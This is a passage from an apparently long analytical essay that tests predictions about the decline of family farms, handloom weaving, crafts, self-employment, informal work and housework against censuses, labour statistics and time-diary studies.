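
Later research supports this. The economist Günther Schmitt cited German studies from the later twentieth century in which hired workers needed at least twice as many hours per hectare as family members. In *Family and capitalist farming*, the Swedish sociologist Djurfeldt (2016) adds that farm technology works on a wider range of farm sizes than people assumed. Following earlier economists, he argues that large farms would have replaced family farms long ago if they had a general cost advantage. A farmer can also hire a contractor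 with a very large combine for a few days a year, and so gain much of the benefit of scale without owning the machine.

The number of family farms depends on the definition. Family members did at least half the work on 93 per cent of farms in the twelve countries of the European Community in 1989, according to work by the economist Berkeley Hill that Brookfield reports. The USDA Economic Research Service instead counts a farm as a family farm if a producer and relatives own most of the business, even if those relatives live elsewhere and hired workers do the farm work. By that definition only about 35,000 American farms in 2003 were not family farms, but much of the family farm's survival in the United States is the survival of family ownership.

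Small family farms have done worse than family farms in general. In 2003, those with sales under $250,000 held 69.7 per cent of American farmland. In the 2025 edition of the government's annual report, summarised by Illinois Extension (2026), family farms with a gross income under $350,000 held 40.4 per cent, though they were still 86.4 per cent of all farms. The two definitions differ, and inflation pushed some farms over the thresholds without real growth, but the drop in farmland share is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

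The same report shows why headcounts alone can mislead. It gives 1,626,608 small family farms in the 2024 edition and 1,309,622 in the 2025 edition, an apparent drop of nearly a fifth in a year. But their percentage of all farms hardly changed, and the separate national count fell by only 15,000 in 2025, so most of the drop must come from the way the report counted or estimated farms.

In 2003 the anthropologist Jane Adams wrote that North American family farmers seemed to be "on the cusp of virtual elimination". More than twenty years later that is wrong by any count of farms, though one could reasonably argue from land or sales that small farms are losing out.

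Wages from other work kept many small farms going. By the mid-1980s, farming provided less than half of the farm population's income in every region of the United States. In a 1987 survey, 30 per cent of farmers in the European Community and 43 per cent of those in Germany had another paid activity. Until the end of the 1980s, researchers usually assumed that part-time farmers were on their way out of farming. Brookfield argues that part-time farming had become a normal and lasting arrangement.

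### Counting the world's farms

*The State of Food and Agriculture 2025*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), estimates that the world has just over 571 million farms. About 85 per cent are smaller than 2 hectares, and together they cover about 9 per cent of agricultural land. Farms of over 1,000 hectares make up 0.1 per cent of the total and cover more than half the land. Most of these very large farms are in Australia, Russia, the United States, Brazil and Argentina. Agricultural land includes pasture, so a hectare of an outback cattle station counts the same as a hectare of rice field.

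Smallholders produce more food than their land would suggest, though estimates of how much vary. FAO, using production records from 77 countries, puts their share at 16 per cent of the dietary energy in crops. In *Which farms feed the world and has farmland become more concentrated?*, Lowder, Sánchez and Bertini (2021) had estimated roughly 35 per cent of the value of all food, assuming that smallholders' share of each country's food equals their share of its land. The two figures measure different things in different sets of countries, so the gap between them does not show a decline.

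The same caution applies to the number of farms. Lowder and colleagues counted more than 608 million in 2021 and FAO estimated 571 million in 2025, but the difference does not mean that 37 million farms disappeared. The 2021 total covers 179 countries and the 2025 total covers 131. Lowder and colleagues used each country's latest census, which for Angola, Cameroon, Chad and several others dated from around 1970. FAO used only data from 2006 onwards, which gave 582 million farms, and projected that total forward to 2025.

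Lowder and colleagues also thought their total was too low, because about 30 countries had no figure and some censuses in Africa and Asia left out farms that belonged to companies or governments. CGIAR's *Farms worldwide* estimates 656 million farms in 2020 and projects 624 million in 2030. Greyling and Pardey put the 2020 figure at 668 million. The totals are for about the same date, but they differ by more than the number of farms could plausibly change in five years.

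Differences between estimates of land shares can also be mistaken for real change. *Who Owns The Farmland?*, published in the journalist's newsletter Thin Ink, compared Lowder and colleagues' estimate that smallholders had 12 per cent of land with FAO's 9 per cent. It took the difference as a sign of consolidation, while warning that the methods differed. The warning deserves more weight than the conclusion, since coverage alone can change such figures substantially. When Lowder and colleagues added Australia and other countries to an earlier dataset, the share of land on farms over 1,000 hectares rose from nearly 20 per cent to nearly 40, largely because of Australia.

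Greyling and Pardey tracked the same 168 countries and found that the number of farms rose by 57 per cent, from 426 million in 1971 to 668 million in 2020, while the average farm shrank from 7.6 to 4.5 hectares. World population roughly doubled, so the number of farms per person fell by about a quarter. Agriculture's share of world employment also fell, from about two fifths in 2000 to about a quarter in the early 2020s. For the world as a whole, the claim that small farms were disappearing was wrong about the number of farms for half a century, although agriculture's share of employment moved in the predicted direction.

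Rich and poor countries have moved in opposite directions. FAO compared 43 countries that held a farm census in both the 2000 and the 2020 rounds:

| Country income group | Countries compared | Latest average farm (hectares) | Average rose in | Average fell in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 1.3 | 0 | 2 |
| Lower-middle | 6 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Upper-middle | 6 | 3.3 | 2 | 3 |
| High | 29 | 73.4 | 22 | 6 |

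One upper-middle-income and one high-income country showed no significant change. The high-income row is reliable, but the rows for poorer groups are based on only a few countries, and most smallholders live in those groups. Half the farms in rich countries are smaller than about 13 hectares, far below the average, which a few very large farms pull up.

Thin Ink reports that the research behind FAO's figures found farms consolidating in India, Argentina and most of Europe, and fragmenting in Brazil, Nepal, Pakistan and Senegal. In the United States, the number of farms and the size of the median farm have both fallen, which consolidation alone does not explain.

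Hobsbawm was broadly right about western Europe, but the regions he treated as exceptions contained nearly all the people his claim was about. According to FAO's regional figures, about 79 per cent of the world's farms are in three of those regions, sub-Saharan Africa, China and South Asia. The share rises to about 89 per cent if the rest of East and South-east Asia is included.

Forecasters now predict a later date for the decline. FAO expects the number of farms to halve by the end of this century, although it expects an increase in sub-Saharan Africa. Down To Earth's *World moving towards larger farms, driven by declining rural populations* describes a research team's estimate that one measure of average farm size may triple by 2100. Even if FAO is right, about 285 million farms would remain.

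### Are smallholders staying or stuck?

The number of small farms can rise even if small farming is not doing well. A competing explanation is that families have more children than the towns can employ, so heirs divide the land and stay because they have nowhere else to go. If a family with 3 hectares splits them between two children, the census counts two smallholdings of 1.5 hectares in place of one medium-sized farm, though nobody has chosen to become a smallholder.

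The evidence from sub-Saharan Africa largely supports this. Farms there have generally become smaller as the population has grown. In a study of selected countries over time, FAO found that population density explained changes in average farm size better than economic growth did. In South Asia the number of farms has risen sharply since the 1970s. Brookfield cites Indian research in which many of the new farmers came from landless families. They rented plots, often smaller than a hectare, and hoped to build them up if they could avoid moneylenders. Smallholder households also make up most of the world's poor. Lenin would have seen this as the slow ruin he expected.

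Studies of particular rural districts show that small farms sometimes empty out when other jobs appear, as we would expect if people stayed only for lack of other work. The economic historian Fernando Collantes found that young people in northern Spain left in large numbers for the cities in the late twentieth century. Their parents often encouraged them, knowing that the farm would end when the parents retired or died. Neighbours bought or rented most of the land, some was left unused, and many farmhouses became holiday homes. Collantes thought these families could compete with capitalist farms for land, credit and customers, but that their children left because city wages came with services and opportunities that the villages lacked.

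In south-west Germany, by contrast, small farms stayed when jobs appeared. By the 1950s people there commonly worked in a factory and kept a farm, and Japanese families had combined the two even earlier. In coastal China in the 1980s, many farmers near the cities took jobs close to home. They kept the rights to their plots but rented them to better-funded tenants, who brought in migrants to do the farming.

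Brookfield argues that other work helps family farms survive only where people can reach it from home. A father can earn a wage at a factory ten kilometres away while the household keeps its cows, but children who take factory jobs four hundred kilometres away leave for good. This reverses the rival reading for part of the record, because where jobs are close by, they keep smallholdings going.

Distance matters less when one family member leaves and sends money home. Djurfeldt noticed that the smallest farms in Nepal sell less than a tenth of what they grow, while the smallest in Tanzania, a poorer country, sell more than 60 per cent. He suspected that wages from relatives in the Gulf and elsewhere were subsidising the Nepalese farms, though he did not test this. If he is right, a household can be counted as a farm for decades while getting little of its cash from farming. Many African farm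 families also began to earn a larger share of their living outside farming in the late twentieth century, without moving. The sociologist Deborah Bryceson called this "de-agrarianization", and some scholars expected it to end in families giving up farming. Brookfield thought farmers had long earned some of their living this way and that the practice was spreading.

Village studies of surviving smallholders tend to find good reasons for survival, because researchers can ask people in the village why they stayed but can't ask those who have left. Careful interviewing doesn't remove this bias. Censuses record that a farm exists but provide little information about whether its household wants it. Collantes's account is useful because he studied people leaving as well as staying.

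Brookfield and his colleague Helen Parsons suggested in 2007 that most of the world's farm families would soon see images of a different life on television. They thought this would probably lead to households whose members worked in several occupations, with only one still farming. They expected smallholding to change form rather than end, and the change had already begun in Spain, Japan and coastal China.

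### What governments did

Policy complicates every verdict so far, because governments have subsidised small farms, created them, merged them by force and broken up the results.

Subsidies cannot explain why families outcompeted hired crews on the Great Plains for decades before modern farm support began in the 1930s. Nor do they explain the stable German farm sizes that Kautsky had to concede in 1899. After the 1930s, support became so widespread that no rich country offers a clean comparison. It probably kept some farms in business, but, as Lipton pointed out, it did not stop the number of farms from falling.

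In France, policy helped produce the outcome that Mendras forecast, and the likely readers of his book were among those steering that policy. In 1967 he wondered whether the state should pay for rapid modernisation, and wrote that it might be wiser to invest elsewhere and let farming change more slowly, with subsidies, legal reform and technical advice. In 1984 he counted senior officials, politicians and farm leaders among those who had brought about the end of the peasantry, and said they were the people least willing to admit it.

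Governments have also used land policy to make farms larger or smaller. In Ghana, Tanzania and Zambia, farms of 5 to 100 hectares have grown in importance in recent years. The buyers in Zambia were mostly salaried townspeople and better-off villagers, and few were smallholders who had expanded. Researchers cited by Lowder and colleagues attribute the change to how the state allocates land and spends its farm budget. Chile's land reform of 1964 to 1973 instead gave families their own plots. Many followed official advice to specialise in table grapes for export, fell into debt to the fruit companies, and lost their land. Those who kept a wider mix of crops on smaller farms did better.

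Collectivisation changed farm structure faster than anything else. The Soviet government from the late 1920s and the Chinese government in the 1950s merged family farms into much larger units, partly to move the surplus from the countryside to industry. Small farms did disappear in both countries, but this does not confirm Engels's forecast, because he expected competition to eliminate them.

In much of the former Soviet Union, the successors of the collective farms still dominated rural life when Brookfield wrote in 2008, and family farms were not the main form of production. In China, by contrast, the government divided the land among families again in the early 1980s. The collectives had organised the work in teams of 30 to 40 households, so a count that treated each team as one farm would have shown a huge increase in smallholdings, though the same people were working the same fields.

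Chinese villages kept control over who received which land, and residence permits, which the government relaxed in the 1980s but did not abolish, made it hard for rural people to settle in the cities. The new farms therefore did not arise from free competition between large and small ones. In FAO's latest data, 96 per cent of Chinese farms are under 2 hectares. China and India together have around half of the world's farms, so a good part of the global survival of smallholders comes from the Chinese government's decision about how to divide the country's land.

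## Craft workshops, small shops and informal work in trade histories and labour statistics

In the *Manifesto*, Marx and Engels predicted that independent small producers, including craftsmen, small shopkeepers and peasants, would dwindle in number and that they would become wage workers. They gave no date for either change. Trade histories can test the first prediction for particular crafts, and statistics on self-employment can test both for whole economies.

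### English handloom weavers

Bythell writes in *The labour force*, a chapter of his 1969 book on cotton handloom weavers, that they did not exist as a body before the 1770s. Until then spinners could seldom make cotton yarn strong enough for the warp, the threads that run the length of the cloth, so weavers crossed cotton with linen. Richard Arkwright's spinning machine solved that problem, and later machines made yarn very cheap. According to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and about 300 by the mid-1790s.

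Merchants now had more yarn than the existing weavers could use, and thousands of people took up weaving, including many former spinners. Weavers of muslin, a fine cotton, prospered. *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (Chapman, 1904) quotes a description of them around 1793 delivering their work in top boots and ruffled shirts. But weavers of fustian, a coarser cloth that people could quickly learn to make, were already in distress by then.

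Acemoglu and Johnson reprint estimates of the workforce that the statistician George Wood published in 1910:

| Year | Cotton handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

The weavers' pay fell sharply long before their numbers did. Wood put it at 20 shillings a week in 1806, twice what a factory worker earned, but only about 8 in 1820 and 6 in 1830, while factory pay stayed near 10. By Chapman's figures for the worse-paid end of the trade, which he thought held for a large part of it, a week's earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 83 pounds in the early 1830s.

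Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for most of the fall in hand weavers' pay, but this does not explain the years before 1820 well. Schulze-Gaevernitz, a German economist, pointed out that Lancashire had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, against 200,000 handlooms, and that there had been an inquiry into the weavers' distress as early as 1808. He blamed the distress on the industry's move into the world market. In 1820 the factories still employed only 11,000 weavers, yet hand weavers' pay had already more than halved. Pay might have fallen even without competition from machines, because the trade was easy to enter and had gained 56,000 people in 14 years. The power loom's role is much clearer from the 1820s onwards.

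Low pay then helped to keep hand weaving alive. Suppose a mill can weave a piece of cloth for 8 pence, including the cost of the loom and its power, and a hand weaver charges 12. The merchant will buy from the mill unless the weaver drops the price to 7. Many weavers made similar cuts. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, quotes an official named Symons, who wrote in 1839 that handlooms were still used for many fabrics only because wages were so low. Early power looms also offered limited savings, because workers had to keep stopping them to treat the warp. In 1819 John Kennedy, a Manchester cotton spinner, still doubted that the labour they saved was worth the cost of the power and machinery.

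Handloom weavers also had few other jobs to go to. The first power-loom weavers were nearly all women, with children to help them. Many men disliked factory discipline and valued choosing their own hours, but cotton factories could not have employed most of them before the 1820s. Allen adds in *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions* (2016) that the handicraft sector was so large that it took a long time to destroy. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), he argues that competition between factories and handicraft producers kept the average British wage flat during the Industrial Revolution, although output per worker rose.

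Young weavers were the first to leave the trade. W. E. Hickson, an assistant commissioner for the government's inquiry into the weavers, reported in 1840 that young men were either earning better wages or giving up weaving. Many of those who remained were old people with failing sight, whose children had married and moved away.

The sources disagree about when cotton handloom weaving ended. Bythell writes that the weavers had "effectively vanished" by the late 1840s, but Wood puts their number at 53,000 in 1847 and 23,000 in 1856. Much of Timmins's *The Last Shift* (1993) is about the hand weaving that survived into the mid-Victorian period. Hickson's report suggests an even later decline. Everyone he asked told him that almost as many cotton handlooms were at work as ever, because the power loom had created a market for its own cloth. Wood's series, however, shows the number of weavers falling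 by 44 per cent between 1831 and 1839. Either the witnesses were mistaken or Wood, writing seventy years later, dated the fall too early.

The *Manifesto* deserves little credit for predicting the decline of hand weaving, since most of the weavers had gone by 1848. Its second claim had also come true earlier than it implied. By the 1830s, according to Schulze-Gaevernitz, most weavers rented their looms or were deep in debt, so they had become dependent workers while still weaving by hand at home.

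The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that he was generalising from spinning, whose displaced workers had found work as weavers. By 1821 he had changed his mind. His first view was wrong about the weavers, and for a generation it was doubtful even for the cotton industry as a whole. By Wood's figures the industry employed 366,000 people in 1820 and 371,000 in 1850, although factory jobs had more than doubled. The 1840 inquiry rightly expected the hand-weaving trade to decline and advised the weavers' friends to help them into other work. Some people at the time doubted that a machine would ever weave cloth needed only in small quantities or subject to quick changes of fashion. Hand weavers of such cloth did last longest, but this did not save the trade.

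### Indian handlooms

Indian weavers faced competition from the same Lancashire mills. Marx wrote in the *New York Daily Tribune* in 1853 that the British had broken up the Indian handloom and destroyed the spinning wheel. Around 1900 the nationalist historian Romesh Chunder Dutt described the ruin of Indian weavers, and Gandhi later campaigned for hand-spun cloth to save village industry from the mills.

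Marx was right about spinning, which had mostly died out as a source of income by the late nineteenth century, but weaving survived. *Counting Handloom Weavers in India*, by the Indian economic research institute NCAER, reports that the government's 2019-20 handloom census counted about 2.67 million weavers and 850,000 allied workers, who do jobs such as preparing the yarn.

The historian Tirthankar Roy explains much of this survival in *Traditional Industry in the Economy of Colonial India* (1999). Cheap machine-made yarn ruined the spinners, but it was the weavers' main raw material, so it cut their costs as well as their competitors'. Power looms did best on long runs of plain cloth. Many Indian buyers wanted saris with woven borders and patterns that varied by district, and changing the design every few pieces removed much of the machine's advantage. Weavers of plain cloth suffered far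 more. Weavers who carried on often adopted better handlooms and moved to towns where merchants could supply yarn and find buyers.

Douglas Haynes's *Small Town Capitalism in Western India* (2012) describes how some of these weavers switched to electric looms. From the 1930s, families in the region's weaving towns began to install the looms, often second-hand, in small workshops. They stopped weaving by hand but stayed in the trade, and many stayed in the same neighbourhoods. Maharashtra, one of the main centres of small power-loom workshops, had only 2,882 handloom weavers in 2019-20, according to *State/UT-wise number of handloom weavers and allied workers*, published by the Indian government's press office, PIB.

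After independence, the Indian government subsidised weavers' co-operatives, required spinning mills to supply some of their yarn in the form that handlooms use, and in 1985 passed a law reserving certain kinds of cloth for handlooms. These policies may well have prolonged handloom weaving, but the trade had already survived from the 1850s to the 1940s with little help from the state.

India's handloom censuses counted about 6.7 million weavers and allied workers in 1987-88, 6.6 million in 1995-96, 4.3 million in 2009-10 and 3.5 million in 2019-20. The number fell by about 2 per cent a year between the last two censuses, while the number of English handloom weavers fell by about 9 per cent a year between 1831 and 1850.

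The number of Indian households in handloom work rose by 13 per cent, from 2.78 million in 2009-10 to 3.14 million in 2019-20. The number of handloom workers fell by almost a fifth over the same period, because the average household had 1.6 of them at the first date and only 1.1 at the second. When a member of parliament asked whether low incomes were reducing the number of weavers, the Ministry of Textiles replied that the number of households had risen. Households also have a reason to be counted, because the government uses the census to issue identity cards to artisans and yarn passbooks to weavers, according to the ministry's *Fourth All India Handloom Census 2019-2020* (2019).

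Most surviving weavers are not the urban craftsmen whom Marx and Dutt had in mind. Assam and five other north-eastern states have 56 per cent of India's weavers, and Assam alone has 41 per cent. Women in these states commonly weave at home between other work, partly for their own families, so some of this is household production. Across the country, more than 72 per cent of weavers and allied workers are women (PIB 2026).

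Handloom weaving pays badly. Textile Value Chain's *Number and Per Capita Income of Handloom Weavers* (2020) reports that 67 per cent of handloom households in the latest census earned under 5,000 rupees a month, then about $70, and another 26 per cent earned between 5,000 and 10,000. The average in 2009-10 was 3,042 rupees. Prices roughly doubled over the decade, so the average household in 2009-10 could buy more than most households in the bottom group could ten years later. The ministry told parliament that the minimum wage law does not cover weaving, because it is mainly done individually at home.

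Marx's 1853 forecast was right about spinning but wrong about handloom weaving, which still employs millions of people more than 160 years later. If the present decline continues, handloom weaving will eventually disappear, but so late a disappearance would do little to support his forecast.

### German crafts

German economists studied the same question trade by trade. In his history of small trades in nineteenth-century Germany (1870), Gustav Schmoller used Prussian occupational counts to show that many crafts were declining. He doubted that enough independent masters would survive free competition, but thought training, co-operatives and public help could save many of them. In the 1890s the Verein für Socialpolitik, an association of reform-minded economists, sent researchers to study crafts in particular towns and published the results in many volumes.

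Karl Bücher, who led the inquiry, concluded that crafts could lose their independence in five ways. A factory could make the whole product, as with nails, or take over only some of the goods or stages of work. A large firm could hire craftsmen, as when a brewery set up its own cooperage. Customers could switch to something else, leaving the craft with little to make. Or a shop could come between craftsmen and their customers, turning the craftsmen into outworkers who sewed or carved to its orders. These changes look very different in the statistics. If a brewery hires the town's coopers, their shops disappear from a count of businesses, but a count of occupations still includes as many coopers as before.

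Bücher expected some craft work to survive, especially in the countryside, where customers were scattered and wanted things made or mended nearby. Werner Sombart was more pessimistic in *Der moderne Kapitalismus* (1902). He treated craft production as an economic system that capitalism had already defeated, and considered many of the surviving masters little better off than wage workers.

Figures available at the time showed that small firms were gaining workers even as their share of employment fell. In 1899 Eduard Bernstein, who had used the farm census against Engels's forecast, pointed out that employment in businesses with one to five people had risen by about 24 per cent between 1882 and 1895, to some 3 million, while the population had grown by about 14 per cent. Larger firms had grown much faster.

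Germany's Handwerk, or skilled crafts sector, employs about 5.6 million people in roughly a million businesses, according to its national confederation. That is about one German worker in eight. The sector survived by changing what it did. Nailmakers, wheelwrights and most coopers disappeared, while shoemakers and watchmakers came to earn their living largely from repairs and sales. Joiners began to fit factory-made windows, and many tinsmiths became plumbers. Factories also created work for craftsmen, who wired houses, installed boilers and repaired cars. Much of this work has to be done at the customer's house, where a factory cannot compete.

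But the modern total is based on Handwerk as a legal category, which differs from what Bücher and Sombart were writing about. A business belongs to the Handwerk if its trade is on an official list, even if it has several hundred employees. Contract cleaning of buildings is on the list and is one of the largest employers in the Handwerk. Sombart could fairly argue that a cleaning company with 500 staff is a capitalist firm.

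The law also controls who may run these businesses. From around 1870, Germany allowed almost anyone to open a workshop. An 1897 law set up chambers of crafts, and from 1908 only qualified masters could train apprentices. In 1935 the Nazi government required a master's certificate to run a craft business. The American occupiers suspended that rule in their zone after the war, and West Germany restored it in 1953. So crafts had survived more than sixty years of industrial competition before the certificate became compulsory.

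A 2004 reform in Germany showed that licensing affects the number of businesses in a trade. The government stopped requiring a master craftsman's certificate in 53 of the 94 licensed trades. The number of tile-laying businesses then rose from about 12,000 to around 70,000 in roughly a decade, and most of the new ones had no employees. Rostam-Afschar (2014) found that the reform clearly increased entry into self-employment. The amount of tiling is very unlikely to have grown sixfold, but the same amount of work can support many more businesses once employees set up on their own. In 2020 the government brought the certificate back for 12 trades, including tile laying.

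Bücher's forecast was broadly right about crafts that made goods in quantity, and he had allowed for some crafts surviving. His guess that they would survive mainly in the countryside looks wrong, since towns need electricians too. Sombart's forecast was wrong about headcount but right that the independent workshop would stop being the normal way to make things.

### Self-employment in rich countries

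If small producers were sinking into the working class, the self-employed share of all workers should have fallen, and for about a century it did. In the United States it fell from well over a third in the late nineteenth century to under a tenth by the early 1970s. Much of that fall came from farming, but the share outside farming also fell, from roughly 12 per cent just after the Second World War to about 7 per cent. Small shopkeepers in the United States and northern Europe lost most of the grocery trade to chains and supermarkets, but in India small family shops still sell most groceries.

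In *The Fall and Rise of the Petty Bourgeoisie* (1989), the American sociologists George Steinmetz and Erik Olin Wright showed that self-employment in the United States, after declining, had been rising since the early 1970s. They found that its link with unemployment had weakened over time, which made it less likely that the rise came from people setting up on their own because they could not find jobs. The shift towards services, where small businesses are common, explained part of the rise, but self-employment had also grown within older industries, including manufacturing.

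The recovery was small compared with the fall, and it did not last everywhere. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 15 million self-employed people in 2015, or 10.1 per cent of workers. About a third of them had incorporated their businesses, and the standard American series excludes these owners because it counts them as employees of their own companies. An owner who incorporates to save tax drops out of that series even if the work stays the same.

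In Britain the share of workers who were self-employed rose from about 8 per cent in the late 1970s to about 15 per cent in 2019, then fell to around 13 per cent after the pandemic. Giulia Giupponi and Xiaowei Xu (2020), of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, found that people working alone accounted for the growth since 2000, and that their earnings were typically low. A courier who owns a van and drives for one company counts as self-employed, but is much like the dependent workers Marx and Engels expected small tradesmen to become.

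The *Manifesto* was right about the falling employment share in rich countries for more than a century. It was wrong that the share would keep falling until hardly anyone was left, because it levelled off at about a tenth of workers in the United States and stayed higher in much of southern Europe.

### Informal work

Poorer countries were expected to follow the same path. In Lewis's model, growing modern firms eventually hire the petty traders, porters and casual labourers. The anthropologist Keith Hart helped make "informal" the usual word for their work in the early 1970s, after studying migrants in Accra. He found that many people officials regarded as unemployed were earning money in several ways at once. The International Labour Organization (ILO) took up the term in a 1972 report on Kenya.

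In 2018 the ILO estimated that 2 billion people, 61 per cent of the world's workers, were in informal employment in 2016. Its January 2026 outlook expected 2.1 billion in 2026, about 58 per cent. Part of the difference comes from new data and revised methods. The number of informal workers has kept rising, but their share has hardly changed since the mid-2010s.

Growth may still reduce informal work. In the 2018 report, informal work made up about 18 per cent of employment in rich countries and 90 per cent in the poorest. The world average can also stay level or rise while rates fall within countries. Suppose country A has 100 workers, 90 of them informal, and country B has 100 workers, 20 of them informal, for an average of 55 per cent. If A's rate falls to 85 per cent while its workforce grows to 150, and B stays the same, the average rises to 59 per cent. The workforce is growing fastest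 in Africa and parts of Asia, where informal work is most common.

*Informality and Development*, by Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer (2014), largely defends the older expectation that informal work would recede as economies developed. It finds that informal firms are typically tiny and unproductive, and that they rarely grow into formal ones. Informality recedes slowly, as more productive formal firms expand and hire. A study of small businesses in Sri Lanka by Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff (2010) supports this view. It compared own-account workers with employees and employers on ability, background and attitudes, and found that about 70 per cent of the own-account workers were more like employees. Many would probably take a steady job if they could get one.

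India fits poorly with Lewis's expectation that informal work would shrink as economies grew. Its economy has grown quickly since the 1990s, yet nearly nine in ten workers are still informal, partly because formal firms have hired many people without contracts or social insurance. Growth reduces informal work only if it creates formal jobs. Lewis set no deadline, so any verdict is provisional, but so far the informal share of employment has fallen slowly and only in some places, while the total number of informal workers has not fallen.

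### Which trades get a history

Historians study an unrepresentative sample of trades. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, note that writers on technological unemployment usually cite handloom weavers, bank tellers and telephone operators. The hand spinners, mostly women working part-time at home, are far less well remembered by the public. Even for the weavers, Bythell complained that no group of English workers had received more sympathy and less scholarly attention.

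The evidence is uneven both within trades and between them. Much of what we know about English weavers comes from parliamentary inquiries that followed their petitions, and petitioners had reason to stress their troubles. Other witnesses, including some with no sympathy for the weavers, confirm the general picture, but weavers who left early for better work had no reason to petition. Germany's chambers of crafts count plumbers and opticians every year, while nobody keeps figures for wheelwrights. The Indian census finds weavers by looking for looms, so it misses families that have sold theirs. A count of all self-employed people includes the trades that nobody wrote about, but it cannot show which of them disappeared.

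## Housework and domestic servants in time diaries and censuses

Employment figures leave out unpaid housework, so researchers testing a forecast that housework will disappear have to count hours instead of jobs. Censuses do count domestic servants, though incompletely. This section covers both because a family that loses its maid must either do her work itself or leave it undone.

### Forecasts that housework would leave the home

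August Bebel, who led the German Social Democrats, applied the scale argument to the kitchen. In *Woman and Socialism*, first published in 1879, he compared the private kitchen to the small craftsman's workshop and thought that both wasted time and materials. Sarti (2014) reports in *Historians, Social Scientists, Servants, and Domestic Workers* that Bebel instead wanted communal laundries and communal kitchens full of electric appliances. He expected the change to do away with both the servant and her mistress. Sarti cites a text that follows the 1910 edition. Bebel probably added the electric appliances after 1879, when no town yet had a public electricity supply.

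The American writer Charlotte Perkins Gilman expected private business to bring about a similar change. Spinning and weaving had already left the home, and in *Women and Economics* (1898) she argued that cooking and cleaning would follow when trained workers did them for a living. She thought that if someone built an apartment house for professional women with families, with a shared kitchen instead of private ones, it would fill at once.

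In *A Great Beginning* (1919), Lenin wrote that petty housework crushed and degraded women, and he wanted public canteens, nurseries and kindergartens to replace it. This was a programme for the government he led, so it is not judged here as a forecast. Bebel's prediction was conditional on a socialist society. Gilman's forecast can be tested more directly against the records, as can Davis's cautious suggestion in 1981 that private housework might be nearing its end.

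A few communities met something like Bebel's condition. Members of Israeli kibbutzim ate in a common dining hall and sent their clothes to a common laundry, and in most kibbutzim the children slept in children's houses. Parents later began to bring the children home at night, and by the late 1990s almost every kibbutz had given up the children's houses. Many also started charging for meals or closed the dining hall. In 1958 the Chinese government had most rural people eat in communal canteens, which it abandoned in 1961, during a famine. In the Soviet Union, canteens and nurseries took over some of the work, but women still spent long hours cooking and washing at home. Sarti notes that paid domestic workers did not disappear there either. The kibbutz is the fairest test of the three because its members had chosen to join and could vote on the arrangements. They moved much of the work back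 into the family.

### How time diaries work

The newest large diary survey is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which covers 2025. An interviewer telephones one person aged 15 or over in each sampled household and asks what they did the previous day, in order from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and for how long. About 6,100 people took part. Half of the sample reports on a Saturday or Sunday to provide enough weekend diaries to study, and statisticians weight the answers to represent a normal week.

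The published averages include people who did none of an activity that day. On an average day in 2025, 47.9 per cent of women did some housework, which in this survey means mainly cleaning and laundry. Those women spent an average of 1.69 hours on it, so the average for all women was 0.81 hours (0.479 × 1.69). That average can fall because fewer women do housework on a given day or because those who do it spend less time on it.

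People usually report more housework when interviewers ask "How many hours of housework do you do in a week?" than they record in a time diary. A diary is harder to inflate because each day's activities have to add up to 24 hours.

The survey's main weakness is that interviewers record only one activity at a time. If a father starts the washing machine, cooks dinner while it runs and keeps an eye on a toddler, the diary shows only cooking. A machine can therefore cut the recorded time for a task by moving it into the background. The exception is the care of children under 13, which interviewers ask about separately. Adults who lived with such children had at least one in their care for 5.1 hours a day while doing something else. In households with a child under 6, adults spent 2.3 hours a day on child care as their main activity. The survey may also miss the busiest people, who have the least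 time to answer the telephone. A government shutdown left a six-week gap in autumn 2025.

The earliest large American studies recorded a week of each person's time instead of a single day, which gives a much better picture of one person's habits. The National Agricultural Library's *USDA Time-Use Studies* reprints a 1926 account by Hildegarde Kneeland of the US Department of Agriculture, whose staff had persuaded more than 2,000 homemakers to write down everything they did for seven days. The women averaged slightly over 51 hours of homemaking a week, and a third did more than 56. But most of them were middle-class and already in touch with the colleges' advisers on farming and home economics, and the 51 hours is an average for women who ran a household, whereas the modern averages include teenagers and men.

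### Did appliances save women time?

In *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), the sociologist Joann Vanek compared the diaries of the 1920s with surveys from the 1960s. She reported that women with jobs did less housework than women had done fifty years before, but that women without jobs did just as much. Full-time housewives spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s, although by then most had running water, a modern stove and a washing machine.

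The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that many inventions replaced the work of men, children and servants but left the housewife's own work in place or added to it. An iron stove burned less wood than an open hearth, so the husband had less to chop, but it needed regular blacking and let the wife cook several dishes at once. Shops had once delivered groceries, but after families bought cars the housewife drove to fetch them. A growing number of households had sent their washing to commercial laundries or hired a laundress, until the electric washing machine brought that work back into the home. Americans also tried co-operative kitchens and other shared arrangements, which Cowan thought failed largely because families preferred privacy and control over their own meals.

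*Less Work For Mother?*, in Invention & Technology, also reports that American housewives did fifty to sixty hours of housework a week early in the century and still did so half a century later. In the early studies, only the number of small children made much difference to the total, while in the later ones only having a full-time job did.

Women's average housework hours can fall even if housewives' hours stay the same. If housewives do 52 hours a week and women with jobs do 26, the average is 47 hours when a fifth of women have jobs and 39 when half do. Vanek's result is therefore compatible with a large fall in women's average hours if more women took jobs.

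Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, set out to refute Vanek's claim, which sociologists were still repeating. Vanek had worked from published tables, but Gershuny and Harms used the original diaries, many of which had survived in the National Archives, and compared them with later ones over a span of 85 years. They concluded that rural women's housework had fallen substantially.

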